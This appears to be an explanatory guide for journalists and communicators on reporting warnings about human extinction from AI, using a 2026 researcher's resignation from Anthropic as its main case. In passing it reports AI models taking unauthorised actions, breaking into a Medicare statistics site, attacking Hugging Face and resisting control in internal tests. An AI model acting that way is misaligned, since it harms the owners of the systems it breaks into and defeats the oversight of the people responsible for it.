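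Price, a philosopher, illustrates the principle with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Managers at NASA, the US space agency, said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude guide. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He treats that rate as the highest risk anyone might accept from a technology that could destroy humanity.

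The table compares the average tolls. The extinction rows count only the eight billion people alive today.

| Event | Chance | Lives at stake | Average toll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of a shuttle, managers' target | 1 in 100,000 | 7 | 0.00007 |
| Loss of a shuttle, engineers' estimate | 1 in 100 | 7 | 0.07 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 10 million | 8 billion | 800 |
| Human extinction | 1 in 1,000 | 8 billion | 8 million |

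A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction still means far more deaths on average than the shuttle risk the engineers estimated, so "it probably won't happen" is a poor reason to stop discussing it. Price also points out that Nature's editors could not have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the certainty that so large a disaster would require.

However, the principle doesn't specify the probability, or whether a government should fund research, require tests or stop development, all of which have downsides. Suppose that a delay removed the risk of extinction but held up a medicine that would have saved 10,000 people. On average, the delay would save far more lives than it lost if the risk was 1 in 1,000, but it would lose more than it saved if the risk was 1 in 10 million.

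The principle can also justify almost anything if someone names a large enough disaster. With eight billion lives at stake, the average toll stays above the shuttle's 0.07 until the chance of disaster falls below about 1 in 114 billion, and nobody can estimate chances that small. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. Price answers that people must rely on experts to judge which dangers are credible, and that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. His case therefore depends partly on those estimates, and a critic who accepts the principle can still think the experts are guessing.

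The bar for paying attention to a grave warning is low, but reporters still need good evidence before they present the danger as likely. An editor might reasonably assign someone to investigate a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the article should give the risk as 1%.

### Warnings as a sales pitch

*AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that warnings of extinction help to sell AI, whether or not the speaker intends it. AI companies need enormous investment, and a technology that could end civilisation sounds powerful enough to handle office work and justify the spending. Serazio accepts that the danger can also be real.

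This is plausible, but Serazio doesn't show that warnings bring in money. Lennard mentions that AI shares fell during September's warnings, though shares fall for many reasons. Serazio also studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. Advertisers apparently expect customers to respond to convenience, although investors may think differently. If a warning counts as a sales pitch whatever the speaker intends, it is hard to say what evidence could show that one wasn't.

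*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) argues that the executives who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement should have shut down their data centres at once if they thought existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. A signatory could reply that the danger lies in later systems, or that rivals would carry on regardless. The reply about rivals is convenient, so a reporter should ask whether the executive's company supports binding rules that would restrain its rivals too.

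Companies' conduct since then has been mixed. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. Both companies were also reportedly working on more powerful models.

### What an interest shows

A speaker's interest in a claim makes their statement weaker evidence, but it doesn't make the claim false. Suppose you think a claim is as likely to be true as false. An independent expert would make it 90% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from that expert should raise your estimate to 90%. A spokesperson who profits from the claim might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from them should raise your estimate only to about 53% (0.9 ÷ 1.7).

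If the spokesperson would have made the claim whether or not it was true, your estimate should stay at 50%. It shouldn't fall, because the fact that a company wants people to believe its product is powerful isn't evidence that the product is weak. To find out whether the claim is true, a reporter needs evidence that doesn't depend on the company's word.

Many speakers could gain from both alarm and reassurance.

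| Speaker | Possible gain from alarm | Possible gain from reassurance |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Its product seems powerful, and strict rules may burden smaller rivals | More customers and fewer rules |
| Company employee | Influence over a dispute at work, or a public reputation | A secure job and valuable shares |
| Investor | Higher demand for safety products they have backed | Protection for shares that would fall if regulation slowed AI |
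| Campaigner or author | Donations and book sales | Access to officials who prefer moderate voices |
| Academic or journalist critical of AI | Attention for the harms they study | Vindication of earlier doubts about extinction |

Soares ends his essay on courage by asking readers to pre-order his book. Barnett and colleagues begin their critique of that book by saying that critics accuse them of endangering the world through their work, so they have a reason to want Soares to be wrong. Readers should know both facts, but neither shows whose argument is better.

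Interests also affect who speaks. People who already fear AI may be more likely to join a safety team, and people who don't may be more likely to found a company. Members of both groups can be sincere, but neither group is a fair sample of expert opinion.

A statement deserves more weight as evidence of sincerity when the speaker loses something by making it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September, told Axios that he left two months before any of his equity vested (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, 2026). That makes it less likely that he was promoting the company's shares, but it doesn't make him a better forecaster.

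The *Challenger* disaster shows how much damage reassurance can do when it comes from people with a stake in the decision. The day before the launch, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the booster rockets, warned that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. Their managers at first recommended a delay. NASA officials objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted to wait until April. The managers then overruled their engineers. A reporter who had examined only the engineers' motives would have missed that NASA wanted to launch and that it was Thiokol's customer.

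### False balance

False balance means presenting two positions as equal when the evidence or expert opinion behind them is not. One well-known case began in 1998, when the doctor Andrew Wakefield used weak evidence to suggest that the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine might cause autism. *A dangerous balancing act* recounts how campaigners urged reporters with no scientific training to cover "both sides". At one point, about a tenth of British science stories were about the vaccine, and journalists who did not specialise in science wrote more than 80% of those.

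The usual remedy is weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a reporter can still describe both positions but also tells readers which one most of the evidence and experts support. For example, about 97% of publishing climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming, but the public puts the figure at only 57–67%, according to *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*.

Telling readers how many experts take each side may not completely undo the effect of quoting both sides equally. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed Americans how many critics had given a film good, mixed or bad reviews, and asked them to estimate its overall score out of 100. He also showed some of them a comment from the best review and one from the worst, and told them how he had chosen these.

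People who read the opposing comments distinguished less clearly between films that most critics liked and films that divided them. In the first version of the experiment, their average scores for the two kinds of film differed by 34.3 points, compared with 35.4 among people who saw only the counts. In the third version, where people had to rate each comment before scoring the film, the gap was 30.5 points instead of 35.1. These differences are small, but everyone in the experiment saw the exact counts, which newspaper readers seldom see.

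Koehler then repeated the test with economists' opinions on policy. People who read opposing comments were less likely to think that economists agreed enough to guide the government, even on questions where about 90% of them agreed.

Choosing typical comments instead of extreme ones can also skew readers' impressions. In the third film experiment, people who read two typical reviews perceived more agreement among the critics than people who saw only the counts. Two moderate quotations about AI might likewise hide how much experts disagree.

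Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, tested two ways to reduce the influence of science denial in television debates. They told 887 people, mostly German students, about an invented disease and a vaccine against it, then showed them a mock debate. Hearing someone attack the vaccine made people less willing to have it. Inviting five defenders of the vaccine and one opponent, instead of three of each, made no reliable difference.

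Warning people about false balance before the debate helped a little. In both experiments that included the warning, it reduced the damage to people's confidence in the vaccine and their intention to get vaccinated, but it protected their general attitude to the vaccine in only one.

In climate experiments by Megan Imundo and David Rapp, telling readers that experts broadly agree also reduced the weight they gave to people who deny climate change, according to Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021). Statements of expert agreement therefore seem worth including, though Koehler's results suggest that they won't cancel the effect of a vivid quotation.

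All these remedies depend on the reporter knowing which side has the evidence. That is easy to find out for vaccines and climate change, but experts have not reached a similar consensus on extinction from AI, and they disagree about who counts as an expert. Warning viewers about false balance could even make matters worse, because they might apply the warning to whichever side they already disliked.

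Reporters can describe how expert opinion is distributed. If an article quotes only Yampolskiy, who is almost certain of catastrophe, and LeCun, who all but rules it out, readers may imagine two opposing camps, although answers in the 2023 survey of AI researchers varied widely. Reporters can also mistake the survey's median estimate of 5% for a share of researchers. Albergotti's article originally stated that 5% of AI researchers believed the technology would lead to extinction, which made concern about extinction look like a fringe view. Semafor later corrected the error.

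It also helps to separate documented events from predictions. There are records of OpenAI's agent breaking into the Medicare statistics site, so giving equal space to someone who denied it would be false balance. But experts disagree about whether a future system could escape human control, so an article that ignored either those who expect this or those who find it implausible would suggest a consensus that doesn't exist.

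### Whether advocacy costs scientists their credibility

Scientists sometimes avoid recommending policies because they fear that doing so would lose them the public's trust. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University ran an experiment with 1,235 Americans to test whether it does. They published the study in 2017, and one of them described it in The Conversation. Each participant read a short biography of an invented scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts promoting an interview with him. In some posts, he discussed recent evidence on climate change or the risks and benefits of various policies. In others, he called for action in general, for limits on emissions from coal-fired power stations, or for more nuclear power stations.

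Only the nuclear post damaged Wilson's credibility, so the policy itself apparently mattered more than the fact that he recommended one. Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility* quotes the researchers as concluding that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" for certain forms of advocacy.

The experiment can't rule out a small loss of credibility in the other cases. If the researchers divided people evenly, about 200 read each post. By the rule of thumb for sample sizes, comparing groups of that size reliably detects only differences of about d = 0.28 or more.

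The test was also mild, since participants read a single post and never saw the interview. They rated all six posts as more scientific than political, and conservatives found Wilson less credible whether or not he recommended anything. Eos notes that the researchers did not test newspaper opinion pieces, rallies or other subjects. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that scientists should not take them as a "green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

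Later survey results also suggest that public approval of scientists' advocacy depends on the policy. Scientific American reported that the public generally approves of scientists supporting policies, but only 51% of Germans and 62% of Americans approved of them advocating carbon taxes.

An AI researcher who says governments should take the risks seriously is probably in a similar position to Wilson when he called for action in general. One who demands a worldwide halt is recommending a specific, disputed policy and may lose some trust among people who oppose it. Unlike Wilson, AI researchers often work for the companies they want governments to regulate, or for groups that campaign against those companies. Researchers who recommend a policy should therefore disclose these ties and distinguish the evidence from their recommendation.

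### Four checks before quoting a warning

A reporter can use the same four checks for a warning or a reassurance.

1. Relevant expertise. Training AI models teaches people how models behave, but not necessarily how governments will respond or how to forecast rare events. Lists of signatories need checking too. The Leipzig Declaration of 1995, which disputed the consensus on climate change, had 105 signatories, but many worked in unrelated fields and 12 denied having signed.
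2. Access to evidence. Find out whether the speaker ran the test, read the results or heard about them from a colleague.
3. Interests. Tell readers what the speaker could gain or lose, and include anything the speaker has given up.
4. Others with the same access. Look for people who have seen the same evidence, especially any who reached a different conclusion.

Mills's report in Axios on 24 November 2026 is a good case for these checks because it makes very serious claims and outsiders can verify only some of them. Mills's unnamed sources were "familiar with the internal debates" at Anthropic and OpenAI. Readers can't tell how many of them work on safety, have tested the models themselves, or have only heard about the results. Some may have good reason to stay anonymous, since their jobs could be at risk.

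Employees who warn a reporter about their company's unreleased models can have conflicting interests. They may own shares that would lose value if the company could not release its best products, which makes the warning more credible because it goes against their financial interest. But they may also be trying to win an argument at work, and the claim that the models are extraordinarily powerful could please investors.

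Other people with inside knowledge support parts of the account. Mills quotes a public post from September in which Anthropic's head of alignment (research on making AI systems act as people intend) wrote that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. In July, according to Fortune, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to slow automated AI development. This shows that worry was widespread, though the signatories were not necessarily describing the models that Mills's sources had in mind.

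Executives' public reassurances need the same checks. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reports that Coxon claimed many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private, and that his colleague Evan Hubinger supported his warning. Outsiders can't check private conversations, so a reporter should attribute the claim to Coxon and ask the executives about it.

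Some of Mills's sources thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. The companies' replies neither disputed nor confirmed the main claim. OpenAI mentioned new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic warned that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that it might slow down or hold back.

The report's main claims have different kinds of support, so they need different wording.

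| Claim | Support | Wording that fits |
|---|---|---|
| The companies have much stronger models than they have released. | Unnamed sources, and public results such as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem, with an unreleased version of Claude | Both companies have unreleased models with striking abilities, which sources describe as far more powerful than the public ones. |
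| The models are difficult or impossible to control. | Unnamed sources' descriptions of internal tests | Sources say the models have been hard to control in internal tests, whose results Axios did not publish. |
| Many employees doubt that the companies can release them safely. | More than two dozen unnamed sources | According to more than two dozen sources, many employees have these doubts. How many is unclear. |
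| Executives will put profit before safety. | Employees' fears about future decisions | Some employees fear that executives will put profit first. |

The headline of Mills's article went further than her text. It described the models as "too powerful to ever release", although some of her sources thought researchers could solve the problem. Deleting "ever" would have fixed this.

Raw Story repeated the claims the same day and credited Axios, so a reporter who reads both articles still has only one set of sources. Better confirmation would be the test results, or an employee who has worked with the models and is willing to explain why they could or could not be released safely. Anthropic's decision six days later to pause the general release of new advanced models is consistent with the Axios report but doesn't show how many employees shared the sources' fears.

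## Answering a sensational story while it is in the news

On the evening of 8 September 2026, the AI researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". By the next day his post had more than 70 million views, according to PBS News Hour. People who explain AI for a living had to respond to claims they could not fully check. They might spread a mistake if they replied at once, but if they waited for complete answers, other people would explain the story instead.

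### The first hours

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses its manual *Crisis and Emergency Risk Communication* to teach officials how to handle this problem. The manual's six principles are to be first, be right, be credible, express empathy, promote action and show respect. Being first can conflict with being right, so the CDC recommends a short early message that contains only confirmed facts, admits what officials don't know, explains how they are finding out and gives a time for the next update.

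Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, has long warned officials against reassuring people too much. He argues that an official who sounds overconfident makes worried people more worried, because they suspect the official is hiding something or hasn't understood the danger. If the news then gets worse, people may ignore the official's later advice. Sandman would rather officials were slightly too alarming at first, since it is easier to announce later that things are better than feared.

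His argument rests more on experience of past crises than on experiments. It also suits epidemics better than warnings about human extinction, because more accurate figures on an epidemic arrive within days, while an exaggerated estimate of extinction risk might go uncorrected for years. For AI, it is safer to avoid both overconfident reassurance and added alarm.

Before responding, a communicator should find out whether the audience has seen the story, because a reply can introduce a rumour to people who had never heard it. If a response is needed, these steps fit into a few hours:

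1. Find the original words, and note who wrote them and when.
2. Split the story into separate claims. For each one, record who has confirmed it and whether that person had independent knowledge.
3. Write down what you know, what you don't know and what someone is doing to find out.
4. Say when you will provide more, and post an update at that time even if you have learned nothing new.

### What Coxon claimed

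Coxon wrote seven posts, which contained several kinds of claim. The table shows how much support each had by 10 September.

| Coxon's claim | Support | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| People building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. | Two current Anthropic researchers agreed that AI developers believe it could cause extinction. | How many colleagues agree, and whether they accept the date |
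| Neither company is acting responsibly. | Coxon's own judgement | Which decisions he had in mind |
| Both companies are racing to build AI that improves itself. | The companies compete openly, and OpenAI had begun training a much stronger model on 28 August. | How close either company was |
| AI systems will soon be able to "hack anything". | OpenAI's models had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. | Whether "anything" will ever be true |

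The two researchers were Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, and Samuel Marks, who leads a team there that studies how to oversee AI. Marks wrote in a personal capacity that concern was greater among more senior employees, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Both men had inside knowledge, so their replies are better evidence than an outsider's repost. The replies confirmed what people at the company believe, but they don't establish that the belief is correct.

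Coxon offered little evidence of his own. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, complained that he had published no emails, screenshots or examples of leaders ignoring a warning. Ian Krietzberg, a reporter at Puck News, wrote that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed no private information about either company. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported on an interview from the day after Coxon resigned, in which he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would lead it to cut corners.

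That answer doesn't contradict his post, because he may consider the race itself irresponsible. But someone who read only the post could easily think he had witnessed a cover-up, so a careful account has to include his answer.

Forlini went too far when she wrote that Coxon didn't say what people should do. In his sixth post, he made a general proposal, suggesting that the solution "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities" (quoted by the blogger paddo, 2026, in *I Agree With Jacob*).

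Hubinger's reply shows how quickly a quotation can change. He wrote that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The summary of paddo's post changed this to over 10% "this decade", which removes about six years. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quoted him exactly, but then described a company that has no plan and "is not on a path to finding one". This paraphrase leaves out "yet" and "clearly", which makes the admission sound more final than it was.

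### Three years, four months or six weeks

Coxon's length of service at Anthropic affects how much he could have learned there. Fortune ran an Associated Press story under a headline about "what he saw in 3 years of working at the lab", but the text of Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to three years at both companies. Newsday's headline for the same story, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), avoids the error.

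| Time at Anthropic | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|
| Three years | Fortune's headline, which the story beneath it contradicts |
| Four months | Mills's interview with Coxon |
| Ten weeks at most | A July start date, which paddo credits to the Daily Caller |
| About six weeks | A social media post cited by Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* |

Three years is wrong, but the other figures are harder to reconcile. In the same paragraph, paddo gives both the July start date and "four months", yet anyone who joined Anthropic in July had worked there for no more than ten weeks by 8 September. Six weeks would fit a start in late July.

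Four months is the best-supported figure for Coxon's time at Anthropic because Mills interviewed him. It also fits Coxon's statement that he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, which employees get after six months. But both pieces of evidence come from Coxon himself. A reporter should ask him and the company for his start date, and write "four months, by his own account" until they answer.

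The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) handled the uncertainty about Coxon's start date well on the first day. Its reporters wrote that he "said he had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI over the past three years", which is accurate whichever date is right.

Critics can misuse Coxon's short stay at Anthropic too. It weakens Coxon's authority on how the company works, but it is irrelevant to what Hubinger and Marks wrote.

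Other details needed checking. Nolan dated the posts to Monday, a day early. The Associated Press reported that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people" overnight, but X counts views, and one person can view a post several times. Forlini praised Coxon for giving up his Anthropic shares but didn't mention his remaining stake in OpenAI, which Mills had reported the day before.

### How the companies and the critics responded

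Neither company replied immediately. An Anthropic spokesperson later claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the company's tests for dangerous abilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. The spokesperson also acknowledged "unprecedented risks", so the statement wasn't pure reassurance. But Coxon's complaint was that competition makes the safeguards inadequate, which could be true even of the best safeguards in the industry.

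On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for slower AI development. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also supported pacing and promised to give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have.

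A headline saying that Anthropic's boss agreed with Coxon would have been true but incomplete, because Amodei agreed about the danger but not about the remedy. As paddo points out, Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban, whereas Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial pressure but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, especially when Amodei's company was winning the race.

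Some critics thought the coverage had become a panic. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, objected that nobody had shown that software was close to human-level awareness and mass murder. He is right that there is no such evidence, but he attributed the prediction about awareness to Coxon, whose widely quoted posts are about what AI systems will be able to do, such as hack and acquire resources. Coxon did refer to a system's "mind", which may have encouraged the misreading. Bode also added sentience to Hubinger's estimate, which did not include it.

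Mockery can mislead readers as much as alarm does. The headline Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* gives readers a reason to laugh at Coxon before they know what he claimed. It would not help the people who wrote to Tenbarge after she shared a sceptical thread. She described a flood of messages from anxious readers, and from others who couldn't see why an industry would advertise its own danger. (Some critics regard such warnings as a sales pitch.)

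Other readers wanted a source they could trust. Talking Points Memo's *The AI Panic and the Hunt for Reliable Narrators* accepted that the risks might be real and turned to a report by RAND, a research organisation with close ties to the US government. The report's citations led mostly to the small group of thinkers whose judgement the writer already doubted. The report was therefore less independent than it first appeared, though that doesn't make its conclusions wrong. A communicator can save readers some of this checking by saying which sources are independent of one another.

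### What the view count shows

By 13 September, Coxon's first post had 169 million views. Jan Leike's similar resignation from OpenAI in 2024 had drawn 6.1 million, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The difference is weak evidence of whose warning was better founded, because both true and false claims can spread through what Lichtenberg calls an "availability cascade", in which repeated exposure makes a claim seem more plausible.

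Planning may have helped Coxon's posts spread. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting him 18 minutes before they appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared them within 15 minutes, according to paddo. People often brief a reporter before making an announcement, so the timing that sceptics found suspicious doesn't make the announcement false.

View counts also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. Lichtenberg cites a recent Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. The poll may help explain why the public was receptive, but it didn't include a question about extinction.

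To estimate Coxon's effect, a pollster would need to ask the same question shortly before and after 8 September. The Argument's poll, in which 27% of US voters called extinction from AI likely, could serve as the baseline, but it ended in June, which is rather early. The second poll would have had to finish quickly, because Amodei's essay appeared within four days and the Australian prime minister revealed the Medicare breach on 24 September. A change measured in October could have been due to Coxon, the essay or the breach.

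### A 100-word statement

A university press office or a newsroom could have published this on the morning of Thursday 10 September, provided that it really had put the question to both companies:

> Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday, says the company and its rival OpenAI are racing to build AI that could kill everyone. Two current Anthropic researchers say they share his concern. One personally puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, but experts' estimates vary widely. Coxon has published no evidence of specific wrongdoing. He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but feared it might. We have asked both companies what would make them stop training a model, and will post an update by 5 p.m. tomorrow.

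The statement leaves out the view count because mentioning it might make the warning seem better supported than it is. It also leaves out the disputed length of service, which might make the warning seem less well supported than it is. It keeps the word "kill" because Coxon and Hubinger both used it.

After the weekend, an update should add that Amodei largely agreed with Coxon but did not propose to stop training. It should also openly correct any mistake in the first version, since some readers will have seen only that version.

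### Correcting a mistake

Stephan Lewandowsky, John Cook and colleagues recommend a four-part correction in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*. The writer states the fact, warns that a false claim is coming and mentions it once, explains why it is misleading, and then repeats the fact. The explanation matters because people tend to go on using false information until they have something to replace it. For Fortune's headline, a correction might read:

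By his own account, Jacob Coxon had worked at Anthropic for about four months when he resigned. A headline wrongly gave his time there as three years, which was his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Corrections rarely backfire by strengthening the false claim they repeat, according to Lewandowsky and colleagues, who advise writers not to withhold a correction for fear of this. They also advise leaving a falsehood alone if few people have heard it.

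Corrections work, but less well against misinformation already in circulation than against falsehoods invented for an experiment. Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy combined 65 studies in 2018 and found an average effect equivalent to d = 0.75. The effect was about 1.1 for invented falsehoods but only about 0.28 for misinformation already in circulation. People may have believed the real claims for years, or have political reasons to keep believing them.

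This method suits errors of fact, such as a wrong date or an invented quotation, but not Hubinger's 10% estimate, because nobody has a true figure to replace it with. A writer who called it a myth would be presenting a disputed question as settled.

### Preparing readers in advance

Inoculation means showing people a misleading technique before they see it in a real story. The communicator warns them that someone may try to mislead them, then explains what is misleading about a weakened example of the technique.

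The companies' plans to sell shares to the public gave communicators an opportunity to try this. Nolan pointed out in September that both would have to disclose their risks to investors, perhaps including existential ones. An editor could foresee a headline such as "Anthropic admits its AI may end humanity". A short article published beforehand could show readers an invented headline like this and explain that companies list many dangers in these disclosures for legal reasons, including some they consider unlikely. When the real disclosure appeared, readers would know to check what the company had written about likelihood.

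Jon Roozenbeek, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested inoculation in 2022 with short videos about techniques such as emotionally manipulative language. Viewers who saw the videos as YouTube advertisements became about 5% better on average at recognising the techniques. The gain was small, but a video can reach millions of people cheaply. The researchers asked each viewer only one question, within about a day of the video, so the result doesn't show whether people later shared fewer false stories.

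Inoculation can also make people too suspicious. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed experiments on games that teach players to spot fake news. They found that the games mostly made players more likely to call any item false, even a true one, without making them better at telling true from false. This is a serious drawback for AI, because someone who has learned only to distrust frightening language might dismiss "gambling with our lives" without noticing that two of Coxon's colleagues had supported part of his account. An explainer should therefore include a frightening story that turned out to be true, such as the Medicare breach.

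### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

A communicator may hesitate to pass on a grave warning for fear that, if nothing happens, the public will ignore the next one. Tornado warnings in the United States are useful for studying this effect because about three-quarters of them are false alarms and the rate varies from place to place.

Studies of tornado warnings conflict on whether false alarms make people less likely to respond. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found in 2009 that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate went with 12–29% more deaths. Joseph Trainor and colleagues reported in 2015 that people in counties with higher false-alarm rates were less likely to take protective action. But JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern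 states and found that the local false-alarm rate did not predict whether people took shelter. Respondents also thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

All these studies are observational, so places with many false alarms may differ in other ways, such as how sturdy the houses are. The studies suggest that false alarms can do some harm, but not that a single mistaken warning makes people stop listening.

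Warnings about AI are harder to judge afterwards than tornado warnings. A tornado warning expires within the hour, and everyone can see whether a tornado came. Coxon wrote that people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade. If everyone is still alive in 2031, that won't prove the belief was unreasonable, since an event with a 10% chance fails to happen nine times out of ten. Many people will still remember the warning as a false alarm. Trainor and colleagues found that the public disagreed about what counts as a false alarm even for tornadoes.

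Communicators can reduce this problem when they first report a warning. Readers who see "Hubinger thinks there is a better than 10% chance" will understand that the disaster may well not happen, but if they are told "insiders say AI will kill us by 2030", they will conclude that the insiders were wrong if 2030 passes without disaster.

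## Who trains people to communicate about AI risk

For about a decade, wealthy donors who feared AI spent hundreds of millions of dollars to persuade universities, AI companies and governments to take the danger seriously. Some campaigners now think they neglected the public. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, a Washington Post report published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in April 2026, describes a gathering in Berkeley, California, where a former Anthropic engineer, Jeffrey Ladish, urged video makers to explain researchers' findings "to the rest of the world". Andrea Miotti, who runs the British campaign group ControlAI, spoke of a "massive awareness gap". ControlAI's own YouTube videos had drawn just over 8,000 views since the start of 2025, while one video it paid for with an outside creator drew 1.6 million.

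Those figures show how many more people a popular creator can reach. They are weaker evidence that public awareness is low, because most Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll were already concerned about AI. People can worry about a subject and still understand little of it, so what communicators learn to say matters as much as how many communicators there are.

Journalism may be less neglected. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews non-profits, wrote in November 2025 that he wasn't sure the field needed more investment, since there was more technology reporting every day. His review appears in Manifund's database of AI safety grants, under *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*.

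### Journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit founded in 2022, pays reporters to spend a year learning about AI and covering it. According to *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open*, the current fellows began in June with ten weeks of training, followed by a week-long summit near San Francisco and nine months in a newsroom. Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* describes the training for the 2027–28 intake as a three-month programme, though the course lasts about nine weeks, from 7 June to 6 August. Fellows study the fundamentals of AI and journalism, attend guest lectures and submit assignments for grading. Salaries will start at $75,000, up from $60,000 this year.

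In a 2025 appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center set a target of supporting 10,000 "high-quality" stories by 2030. It also reported that 42% of its full-time alumni had moved into journalism jobs at leading outlets. Neither figure measures the accuracy of the fellows' stories. The best evidence on accuracy is a comment from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed. He said that they had read the paper they were asking about, and that their articles contained far fewer factual errors than he was used to.

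Hobbhahn was explaining why he had recommended a $10,000 donation, and he was relying on memory. But interviewees are well placed to spot mistakes in the resulting article, and Tarbell could easily ask everyone its fellows interview to check for them.

The Pulitzer Center, another American non-profit, gives much shorter training to far more people. *Building a Global Community of AI Accountability Reporters* (2026) reports that the Center's AI Spotlight Series trained over 3,000 journalists between 2024 and February 2026, through more than 40 sessions in seven languages. In October 2025 the Center chose eight journalists to become trainers and gave them the curriculum and money to run one or two sessions each. By February they had reached at least 130 people. Homayoon Sarwari, an Afghan journalist, used part of a workshop in Kyrgyzstan to discuss how AI systems affect Afghan asylum seekers.

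The series aims to help reporters hold companies and governments to account "while avoiding both hype and unnecessary alarmism", according to the Pulitzer Center's *AI Accountability Network*. The Center also gives experienced reporters up to $25,000 each for ten-month investigations.

The two organisations worry about different failures. Tarbell, in its appeal, blames inadequate coverage partly on journalists who doubt that AI could transform society within 20 years or put it at serious risk. Pulitzer Center, in *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Each has taken a side in a dispute among experts. Reporters may overlook people who sincerely warn of extinction if they learn to treat it as a corporate story, or fail to look for the best objections if they learn to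 treat doubt as ignorance. These statements come from publicity and may not reflect what instructors teach. An editor with several reporters to train could sensibly use both programmes.

### Video makers

The Frame Fellowship in San Francisco trains people who make videos and other online content. Akshyae Singh, a former start-up founder, and Austin Chen of the funding platform Manifund started it to find new communicators on AI safety. They chose 11 fellows from more than 150 applicants for the first cohort, which ran for eight weeks from January to March 2026. Fellows could use a studio and get advice from successful YouTubers. They had to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society, such as workplace automation or catastrophe.

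The Frame Fellowship advertised flights, housing, meals and a stipend for its first cohort. At least one successful applicant still asked for funding on Manifund to cover travel and living costs, so the support may not have met everyone's needs.

The fellows produced more than 260 pieces, which drew an estimated 7 million views, an average of about 27,000 each, though a few popular videos may account for much of the total. Some fellows reached people whom AI safety organisations seldom reach. Janet Oganah, who was born in Kenya and has spent most of her adult life in London, discusses AI on TikTok mainly in relation to work, and about 70% of her audience are women.

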